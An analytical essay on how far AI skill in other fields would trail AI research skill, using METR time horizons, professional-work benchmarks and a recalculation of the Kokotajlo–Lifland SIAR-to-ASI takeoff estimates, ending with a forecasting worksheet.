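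METR estimated that in March 2025 the best models' horizon for computer use was about one-fiftieth of that in other domains. If the others were at 100 minutes, computer use was at two. In its later measurements, METR (2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a software horizon of 3.5 minutes. Software had therefore passed the two-minute level by then, and

lag ≥ March 2025 − March 2023 = 24 months

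This agrees with METR's own estimate that computer use was about two years behind. Counting doublings gives a rough check. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, which would take 23 months at the 2024 pace of software progress (four months per doubling) or 40 months at the longer-run pace (seven months per doubling). Comparing dates avoids having to choose a pace, although the two horizons here come from different versions of METR's tests.

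The lag doesn't measure how hard the remaining problem is. On OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures its developers examined. A single targeted project might fix that, whereas poor planning could take far longer to fix. METR cautions that inaccurate clicks may not explain the low scores on WebArena, where models can read the web page's structure instead of looking at an image of it.

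A 50-fold difference in time may also exaggerate the difference in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

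If the same curve held for computer use, about 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings between 2 and 100 minutes would need little extra ability. Models might get through those doublings quickly and then slow down. But the curve comes from software tasks, so it may have a different shape for computer use.

Human times are also harder to establish than a formula suggests. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates horizons for maths puzzles that people solve by writing programs, using the times of the five fastest human solvers. Each model's horizon is sensitive to the choice of human baseline, according to the paper. If ordinary solvers took eight times as long as the fastest five, using the ordinary solvers' times would multiply every horizon by eight. This equals three doublings, or a year of progress at four months per doubling.

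A lag stays constant only if both fields improve at the same rate. If they start level, then after time *T*

lag = *T* × (1 − *D*(fast) ÷ *D*(slow))

where each *D* is a doubling time. *Think Fast* (2026) gives an idea of how much doubling times could differ. It measures horizons when models must answer without first writing out their reasoning, and finds doubling times of 246 to 387 days in different categories of task. If those two rates continued for three years, the slower category would end up about 13 months behind. The estimates are noisy, because several categories contain few benchmarks, so the real difference may be smaller.

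METR mostly tested fields in which AI was already fairly strong. It notes that its benchmarks leave out most of the skills needed for management and nursing, the most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. It also cautions that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in eight hours than to what someone who knows the job could do in that time.

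### Where human time is a poor yardstick

Time horizons don't work at all as a measure on one of the broadest tests of remote work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, including architecture, animation, audio editing and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours to produce. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

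The Center for AI Safety, which developed the test with Scale Labs, grouped the projects by how long they had taken people (*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models still failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours.

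Results like these don't yield a useful time horizon, so they can't be used to calculate a lag in METR's sense. A forecaster could instead record the date on which AI work matched a professional's on half of a representative set of projects in each field. The best system on the RLI has reached 15.8%, so freelance work as a whole has not passed the halfway mark, and its lag behind any field that has passed it is still growing by one month each month.

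A task that is quick for a person can require a skill the AI lacks completely. Better planning won't help a model transcribe a song if it can't hear the notes properly. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore complete very long research projects and still fail at a ten-minute task in another profession.

### Strong and weak results side by side

By autumn 2026, AI systems had surpassed experts at some tasks far from AI research but still failed at most of the freelance projects in the RLI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with professional canvassers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helped beginners in a laboratory. Snorkel AI, which sells AI training data, helped fund *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a test whose page lists results for several kinds of professional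 work. The table shows the best results beside one for software.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Text conversations, compared with 19 professional canvassers | AI changed attitudes by 5.9 points more |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 research-level maths problems | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Unfamiliar games with no instructions | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
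| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software tasks at a command line | 64.8% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| SnorkelLegal | Legal work requiring evidence and procedure | 46.0% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries | 45.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 long tasks operating a computer | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5) |
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance underwriting from incomplete evidence | 30.5% (Grok 4.7) |
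| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Financial analysis and compliance | 25.1% (Grok 4.6) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, graded by people | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Novice laboratory trial | Beginners with and without AI help | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

These percentages can't be used to rank the fields, because each benchmark's designers choose how hard to make it. A low score in finance, for example, doesn't by itself show that AI is worse at finance than at software. The best model scores only 16.6% on SWE-bench CLI, another software test that Snorkel lists, which is about as low as the best result on the RLI.

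### What the strong results can show

Persuasion provides the best evidence that AI can surpass experts at work that depends on other people. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with canvassers from a British firm who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The canvassers changed people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI changed them considerably more. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations of real money by 6.6 percentage points and the AI by about 21. People who talked to the AI rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the study measured, including emotional appeal and information about what a donation would achieve.

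The text format probably helped the AI, since canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces. Success at persuasion can also be measured quickly, so developers can train a model to persuade far more easily than to negotiate a five-year contract. The result suggests that a superhuman AI researcher might start with strong persuasive skill if it shared a base model with a system like this one, but it isn't evidence that practising AI research would teach persuasion.

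AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in almost any other field. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. The best score at the benchmark's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, on a slightly different set of problems. When OpenAI released Astra, it announced two new results about the gaps between prime numbers.

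A system specialised in AI research would need a lot of mathematics and would probably be excellent at it. But skill in mathematics is weak evidence of skill in more distant fields, because AI companies have trained their models heavily on it and a program can check many of the answers.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of adapting to something new. The player must work out a game's rules and goal by trying things, so the test is directly relevant to Lifland's argument about learning new work quickly. People can solve every game. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness.

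The same model scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Those features may be legitimate tools, but the large difference shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. The rapid rise also shows that AI can go from a near-zero score to competence in only a few months, so forecasters shouldn't assume that a field where AI now fails is years behind.

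None of this shows how fast Astra could learn tax law or hospital management. The games have fixed rules and give immediate feedback, and OpenAI may have trained on similar ones. A score near 100% would be stronger evidence of how a superhuman AI researcher would do in other fields if the system that earned it had trained only on research, not games.

### What the professional-work results can show

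Agents' Last Exam covers a much wider range of professions. Its tasks include laying out a circuit board, analysing the survival of cancer patients and calculating legal fees from billing records. Gemini 4 Carbon fully completed 45.9% of the tasks but averaged 77.4% with partial credit. Models therefore tend to get much of a job right without finishing it to the required standard.

Many of the tasks are closer to programming than the list of industries suggests. Turning a company's financial filing into structured data is finance work, but a good programmer with a textbook could do much of it. Programs grade the work by comparing it with hidden answers, which rules out most tasks where experts would disagree. An AI specialised in AI research might therefore do well on tasks from many of these industries by writing code, without learning the rest of what their professionals do.

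Insurance underwriting, like the water-damage claims discussed earlier, depends more on weighing conflicting evidence. The best score on SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0, an underwriting benchmark, is 30.5%. Snorkel has a commercial interest in showing that companies need more specialised training data, and its page gives no human score for comparison. The models that lead in underwriting and finance aren't the ones that lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If a single ability determined performance in every field, models should rank similarly on all these benchmarks, apart from noise and differences in how each company ran its model.

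The RLI compares AI with paid professionals. The best system completed 2.5% of projects when the test launched, and Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% less than a year later. Part of that rise comes from better tools and larger budgets. Early systems could spend at most $30 per project, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer systems also used a second AI to criticise the work and send it back for revision. The rise still matters to customers, but it overstates how much the underlying models improved.

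A superhuman AI researcher might avoid some kinds of failure more easily than others. In an analysis of earlier systems, Scale Labs found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7%, technical problems with files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. (A project could fail for more than one reason.) Better habits from long research projects might prevent missing files, or a house that changes shape between drawings. They would help less with an illustration that looks as though a child drew it, because an AI researcher has little reason to learn what makes a drawing look professional.

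The same weakness makes it harder to build training for such work. The Center for AI Safety developed an AI grader and adjusted it until its overall results matched human judgements of earlier models. The grader then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered with the picture was malformed. A grader has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this, and models are bad at that kind of computer work. A field can therefore trail partly because AI can't yet judge the work well enough to train itself.

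However, the grader ranked the models almost correctly. That might be enough for choosing between two training methods, even if its scores are too generous to use as a reward.

### From good answers to practical help

The laboratory trial tested whether AI knowledge helps people with practical work. Hong and colleagues had two groups of beginners attempt a series of laboratory tasks in synthetic biology, one with access to language models and one without. Only 5.2% of the group with AI completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Yet language models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

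Few people finished in either group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may give much better guidance. Still, the trial shows that an AI can outscore experts on a written test without being able to teach most beginners enough to finish the lab work.

How much this result matters for the generality gap depends on the definition of TED-AI, the milestone for matching top human experts. A TED-AI only has to automate remote jobs, so it wouldn't need to handle a pipette, but it would need to supervise someone who does if experts do that remotely. An AI that had spent its training on computer experiments could know the correct procedure but have little experience of working out what a beginner had done wrong from a vague description.

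Benchmarks of professional work leave out much of this interaction. Brand and Burnham (2026) review three of them, including the RLI, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply full automation of a profession. The RLI excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring, and projects whose results take a long time to judge. Agents' Last Exam has 19 computing and maths tasks but only two in education and one in the social sciences.

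Most of the omitted work has little in common with AI research, so a forecaster who averages the available scores will probably underestimate how far an AI specialised in research would trail in "every cognitive task".

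## Turning the gap into a size and a time

Benchmarks can show that AI's skills in other fields trail its skill at AI research, but a forecast of superintelligence needs that lag in months or years. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare the remaining gap in ability with the step before it, estimate how long people would take to close the gap without AI, and divide that time by how much AI speeds up the research. How well skills transfer affects only the size of the gap, and the final answer depends much more on the speedup.

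### Where half a jump comes from

The forecast measures distance in jumps. One jump is the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent one (SIAR), which is twice the distance between an AI company's median researcher and its best one.

A SIAR still falls short of ASI in depth and generality. To become ASI, it has to surpass people by a wider margin and in every cognitive field.

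The extra depth comes from a change in the comparison group. A SIAR only has to stand out against the staff of one leading AI company. The ASI standard uses everyone in the profession, whose median member is less skilled than the company's. If the company also employs the best person in the profession, then

extra depth = 2 × (company's median − profession's median)

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the profession's median member is slightly better than the company's worst researcher. They also assume that the worst researcher is as far below the company's median as the best is above it, though they note that hiring standards may make this untrue. On those assumptions, the extra depth is a bit less than one jump.

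They have no such calculation for generality, which they put at about half a jump. Their only argument is the sentence about skills transferring to other domains, so that figure is a guess about how well skills transfer. The total is 1.25 jumps, which implies about 0.75 for depth.

They then raise the total to 1.5 to allow for changing returns to research. (They write that they expect returns to increase, but raising the total only makes sense if returns fall, which is what they assume elsewhere.) Their 80% interval runs from 0.3 to 7.5 jumps, a factor of five either way. They don't divide it between depth and generality. If depth stays at 0.75, the top of the interval leaves 6.75 jumps for generality, more than 13 times the central guess of half a jump. That guess is therefore much less certain than the two-month median might suggest.

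### From jumps to years of human work

To convert jumps into time, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that a company has built a SIAR but is not allowed to use AI to do research. Its human researchers have to reach ASI on their own, with no new colleagues and no extra computing power. The time they would take is the number of human-only years.

Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so a second jump takes longer than the first. The forecast handles this by assuming that each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI's ability by the same factor. Its worked case goes as follows:

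- When AI first matches the company's median researcher, the field has accumulated a stock of 10 years of research, measured at the pace of 2025.
- Getting from there to a SAR takes five more human-only years. The stock grows from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5, and AI covers one median-to-best distance.
- A jump is two such distances, so it multiplies the stock by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The stock at the SIAR milestone is 15 × 2.25 = 33.75, and the jump takes 18.75 years, which the forecast rounds to 19.

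For a further *J* jumps, the formula is

human-only years from SIAR to ASI = 33.75 × (2.25^*J* − 1)

With no generality gap, *J* is 0.75 and the answer is 28 years. Adding the half jump for generality raises it to 59 years, so humans alone would need 31 more years to make the system general.

Lifland thinks this part of the method is its biggest weakness. On AXRP, he says it is hard to know how to ask about human-only years, and that he roughly extrapolated some of Kokotajlo's ideas to the later milestones. A survey wouldn't help much, because nobody has seen human researchers try to improve a system much better at research than they are.

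### From human years to days

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 250 for a SIAR and 2,000 for an ASI. If it rises exponentially with the share of the work completed, then

calendar years = (human-only years ÷ *m*₁) × (1 − *m*₁ ÷ *m*₂) ÷ ln(*m*₂ ÷ *m*₁)

where *m*₁ is the multiplier at the start and *m*₂ the multiplier at the end. Going from 250 to 2,000 is equivalent to a constant multiplier of about 594. The table gives the results for four sizes of generality gap, with 0.75 jumps for depth and without the upward adjustment to 1.5.

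| Generality gap (jumps) | Total distance (jumps) | Human-only years | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 28 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 59 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 106 | 65 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 280 | 172 |

The formula reproduces the published results. It converts the simulation's median of 95 human-only years to 0.16 calendar years, or about two months, as in the forecast. For the previous step, with a multiplier rising from 25 to 250, it converts 19 human-only years to 0.3 calendar years, which also matches.

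The 95-year figure is higher than the table's 59 for two reasons. Using 1.5 jumps instead of 1.25 raises the 59 to 80. The rest of the difference comes from the simulation, which draws the uncertain values many times and takes the median result. Because the costs compound, that median is higher than the result of putting each value's median into the formula once.

A gap of two jumps is four times the published guess, but it delays ASI by only about four and a half months. A reader who strongly doubts that research skills transfer could therefore accept every other number in the forecast and still expect superintelligence within six months of a SIAR. Much of the argument about transfer has little effect on the model's date, because the model assumes that a SIAR makes all the remaining work hundreds of times faster.

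### The numbers that matter more

Kokotajlo and Lifland also work through a case in which going from an automated median researcher to a SAR takes ten human-only years instead of five, well inside their 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. The stock then grows from 10 to 20, each jump multiplies it by four, and it reaches 80 when the SIAR arrives. Even with the same multipliers, the calendar times become much longer.

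| Generality gap (jumps) | Five human-only years to SAR | Ten human-only years to SAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 days | 90 days |
| 0.5 | 36 days | 229 days |
| 1 | 65 days | 1.4 years |
| 2 | 172 days | 6.0 years |

In the ten-year case, a gap of two jumps takes over five years longer to close than a gap of half a jump. The finding that the gap hardly matters therefore depends both on AI being fast and on research being fairly easy to continue. The ten-year case is not especially pessimistic, because the returns to research it implies are close to what Tom Davidson, who built an earlier model of AI takeoff, considered most likely in 2022. He has since lowered his estimate.

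The multipliers are uncertain too. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 250 by estimating that a SAR would speed up research 25 times, then multiplying by ten for a SIAR's better research taste. They reached 25 partly by adjusting the results of a March 2024 survey. In it, five current or former employees of leading AI companies guessed how fast overall progress would be if their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. Their guesses ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace. After adjustment, the 90% interval ran from 5 to 112.

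If the true multiplier for a SAR is 5 and the later multipliers shrink in proportion, every calendar time in the tables becomes five times longer. In the five-year case, getting from SIAR to ASI would then take about six months if the gap is half a jump and 2.4 years if it is two jumps. With a SAR multiplier of 112, the half-jump time would fall to eight days.

The published 80% interval for this step already runs from about four days to more than a century. But it leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among the things they had no time to model. (They also think the slow end of their human-only estimate, a million years, is probably too high.)

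Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a smaller speedup. Assuming a SAR in 2027, they estimated that getting from SAR to SIAR would take human researchers 11.5 years, but only one calendar year with the AI speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates were 19 years and 0.3 years. Dividing the human time by the calendar time gives an average speedup of about 11 for FutureSearch and about 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland, though these figures are rough because they divide medians. FutureSearch published no forecasts beyond the SIAR, but if its speedup were lower by the same factor in the last step, that step would take about 200 days instead of 36.

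The speedup could be lower because some research steps have to happen one after another. A July 2026 report featured in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on working in parallel could delay explosive progress even after AI has automated AI research.

The forecast may also overestimate how much an AI's growing generality speeds up further progress. An AI that learns hospital management doesn't become better at designing training runs as a result, but the forecast's multiplier keeps rising towards 2,000 throughout the step. If it stayed at 250, the half-jump case would take 87 days instead of 36. That correction is fairly small compared with the uncertainty about whether 250 is right.

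### Letting part of the work run at ordinary speed

All of these calculations divide every hour of work by the multiplier. Suppose instead that 5% of the 31 human-only years added by the generality gap consists of waiting for something outside the company, such as the results of a clinical trial or access to a hospital's records. A SIAR would have to wait just as long as a person, so

time added by the gap = (31 × 0.05) + (31 × 0.95 ÷ 594) ≈ 1.55 + 0.05 = 1.6 years

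If AI speeds up everything, the same half jump adds only 19 days. Waiting makes up one-twentieth of the work, measured by how long it would take humans alone, but nearly all of the calendar time. In the basic half-jump case, adding just 36 days of waiting, about 0.3% of the extra work, would double the time from SIAR to ASI from 36 days to 72.

Amdahl's law, that a slow part of a job limits the speed of the whole, is also the basis of an objection to the AI 2027 scenario. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* applies it to the range of skills in the scenario. At the scenario's pace, AIs must become superhuman at biology with limited input from biologists, and at business strategy with little chance to run a business. As an example of what a laboratory can miss, the essay describes a car park that Waymo rented beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco for its idle driverless cars.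 When many of the cars crowded into it at night, they began honking at one another, which evidently none of the developers had anticipated.

Second Thoughts also suggests how AI might reach the 2,500-fold research speedup that the scenario gives for the arrival of ASI. The AI might choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and use a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. Those factors multiply to 2,500. But they save effort on experiments that the company can run in its own data centre, and would not make a customer's five-year contract finish sooner.

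Kokotajlo and Lifland dispute the Amdahl objection that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can't go more than ten times faster. They reply that this treats the amount of the slow task as fixed. Suppose that coding experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to shorten it. If AI chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable, the same coding work still produces ten times the progress. They also say that synthetic data, which AI generates itself, will probably ease the bottleneck in gathering human data.

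The reply works against the claim that a slow task puts a fixed limit on AI research, and it also applies to some outside data. Suppose human researchers would need to try ten teaching methods, one per school year, to find the best. An AI that chose its trials much better might need only two, which would cut the wait from ten years to two. Quick weekly tests might also let it drop some bad methods early.

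But better choices only reduce the number of rounds; they don't shorten each one. If the answer depends on end-of-year exams, the AI must wait at least one school year, however good its research taste. Research taste also can't make a company share confidential negotiations. Synthetic data can help where the builders know enough to simulate the facts, but the forecast gives no reason to think this covers most of the fields where real records are missing. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reply doesn't justify setting the waiting time to zero.

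The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the actual delay could be shorter. Trials in different fields can run at the same time, so a hundred one-year trials may take only a year. Some of the data will also exist before the SIAR arrives, because companies already sell AI for many kinds of work. Waiting for data delays ASI only if it continues after the research is finished. And an AI doesn't need every result to surpass human experts, who have often worked without those results too.

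Estimating the remaining wait in months or years is therefore safer than estimating it as a percentage of human-only work. With a fixed percentage, a two-jump gap would add 12.6 years of waiting just because it contains more human-only work, even if the AI could do all the waiting at once.

### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project simulates research instead of using human-only years. It tracks computing power, coding and research taste, and how improvements in each lead to better AI.

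The model translates research ability into general ability very roughly, using a parameter for how far above a SAR an AI must be to count as a TED-AI. The unit is the distance between a median and a top researcher, which is half the length of a jump in the earlier forecast. Several settings, including this one, can stretch the time from automated coding to ASI beyond six and a half years. The setting that affects that period most is how quickly research taste improves as AI gets more capable.

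A simplified version of the model shows why the size of the gap can matter more here. With the April 2025 forecast's median settings, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes about 30% less time than the one before. In the newer model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste were improving.

Suppose the first doubling takes three months. If each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, four doublings take 7.6 months and eight take 9.4, so the last four add less than two months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, four doublings take 16 months and eight take 49, so the last four add nearly three years. A mistake about generality would therefore put a forecast off by weeks if progress accelerates steeply, but could put it off by years if progress slows down.

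The full model is less pessimistic because it also includes better coding and a growing supply of computing power. Its median takeoff is slower than the earlier forecast's, but it gives a 38% chance that takeoff will be at least as fast as that earlier median. In 17% of simulations, successive doublings speed up at least as sharply as with the earlier forecast's median settings.

The earlier model assumed no growth in computing power, so its simulations tended to produce either a very fast takeoff or a very slow one. In the newer model, a stalled system can still advance when the company gets more chips. A forecaster who expects a large generality gap should therefore also ask how much hardware the company would add while AI was closing that gap.

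Lifland adjusts the model's output using his own judgement. He raises the probability of getting from automated coding to ASI in less than one year from 26% to 30%, and in less than three years from 43% to 60%. His main reasons are that AI might also automate chip design, chip production and the wider economy, and that AI companies could move to research that needs less computing power. On the AXRP podcast, he put his median for the period at two years and his 80th percentile at about ten. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

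The effect of missing data is also a matter of judgement, because the model implicitly assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland gives possible data bottlenecks as one reason for pushing back his date for automated coding, but data isn't among his main reasons for adjusting takeoff. He may be right that automating the wider economy would speed things up on balance, since it would also generate data from many fields. But the model can't show how large either effect is.

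The group's forecasts moved earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the group reported slightly shorter timelines again and somewhat more confidence in them. Its November update is headlined "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

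An earlier date for automated coding can change the speed of takeoff in the model, though it doesn't directly change the size of the generality gap. The share of simulations with doublings that accelerate at least as sharply as in the earlier forecast rises from 17% to 35% when counting only those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. This is partly because the AI Futures Project assumes that coding and research taste tend to improve quickly together. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right. He notes that if automation comes later, companies will have far more computing power, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

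An earlier start also leaves less time for deployed systems to collect data from other fields. A company that reaches a SIAR in 2028 will have had customers in medicine and finance for fewer years than one that reaches it in 2035. The remaining wait could therefore be longer even if the research goes faster. Neither model includes this effect.

### A worksheet

The following steps estimate how much longer generality takes after a SIAR arrives. The constants come from the two worked cases in the April 2025 forecast.

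1. Write down the probability that the gap is zero, either because a SIAR would already be general or because AI would have automated other fields first.
2. For the remaining probability, choose two or three possible sizes for the gap, in jumps. Call each one *G*. Half a jump is the published guess.
3. Convert each size into human-only years. If research is fairly easy to continue, use 62 × (2.25^*G* − 1). If it's harder, use 226 × (4^*G* − 1). A half-jump gap gives 31 years with the first formula and 226 with the second.
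4. Divide by an average multiplier. The published numbers imply about 594. If a SAR speeds up research 5 times instead of 25, use about 119.
5. Estimate how much waiting for outside data, trials or permission would remain after the research is finished, and add it without dividing. Leave out any waiting that fits into the preparation time your target allows.
6. List the totals from shortest to longest with their probabilities, and read off the median and the chance of a long delay.

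A reader might give a 20% chance to no gap, 50% to a half-jump gap with six months of remaining waits, and 30% to a one-jump gap with three years of waits. If she uses the easier research case and an average multiplier of 100, the half-jump gap adds about four months of research and six months of waiting, or about ten months in total. The one-jump gap adds about nine months of research and three years of waiting. Her median delay is therefore about ten months, with a 30% chance of nearly four years.

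If she switches to the published multiplier of 594, her median falls to seven months and her long case to just over three years. A speedup nearly six times larger shortens her estimates only modestly, because they consist mostly of waiting. She would learn more by finding out whether the three-year wait is real than by improving her estimate of the multiplier.

### Common errors

The gap between two median dates can differ from the median time between the two events, although people often subtract the dates to estimate that time. Kokotajlo and Lifland give median dates of November 2027 for a SIAR and April 2028 for ASI, which are five months apart, but their median time for the step is two months. On AXRP, Lifland gives median dates for an automated coder and a TED-AI that are three years apart, but his median time between them is about 1.25 years.

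The gap between the median dates of two milestones can differ from the median wait between them. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In one, the first milestone arrives in 2028 and the second in 2029. In another, they arrive in 2030 and 2036, and in the last, in 2035 and 2036. The median dates are 2030 and 2036, six years apart. But the waits are one, six and one years, so the median wait is one year. Estimating the median wait therefore requires calculating the wait within each future before taking the median.

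The April forecast and the AI Futures Model measure the gap in different units, which are easy to mix up. "Half a jump" in the April forecast is one median-to-top distance in the AI Futures Model, so entering the earlier guess into the later model as 0.5 instead of 1 would halve the gap by mistake.

The starting point also affects how long the work takes. If a company tried to make its system general as soon as it had a SAR, the stock of research would be 15 years instead of 62, so half a jump would take only 7.5 human-only years. But at a SAR's multiplier of 25, those 7.5 years would take about 110 days, compared with 19 days for the 31 years of work after the SIAR stage. Combining the SAR's small stock with the SIAR's large multiplier would give an estimate of under eleven days.
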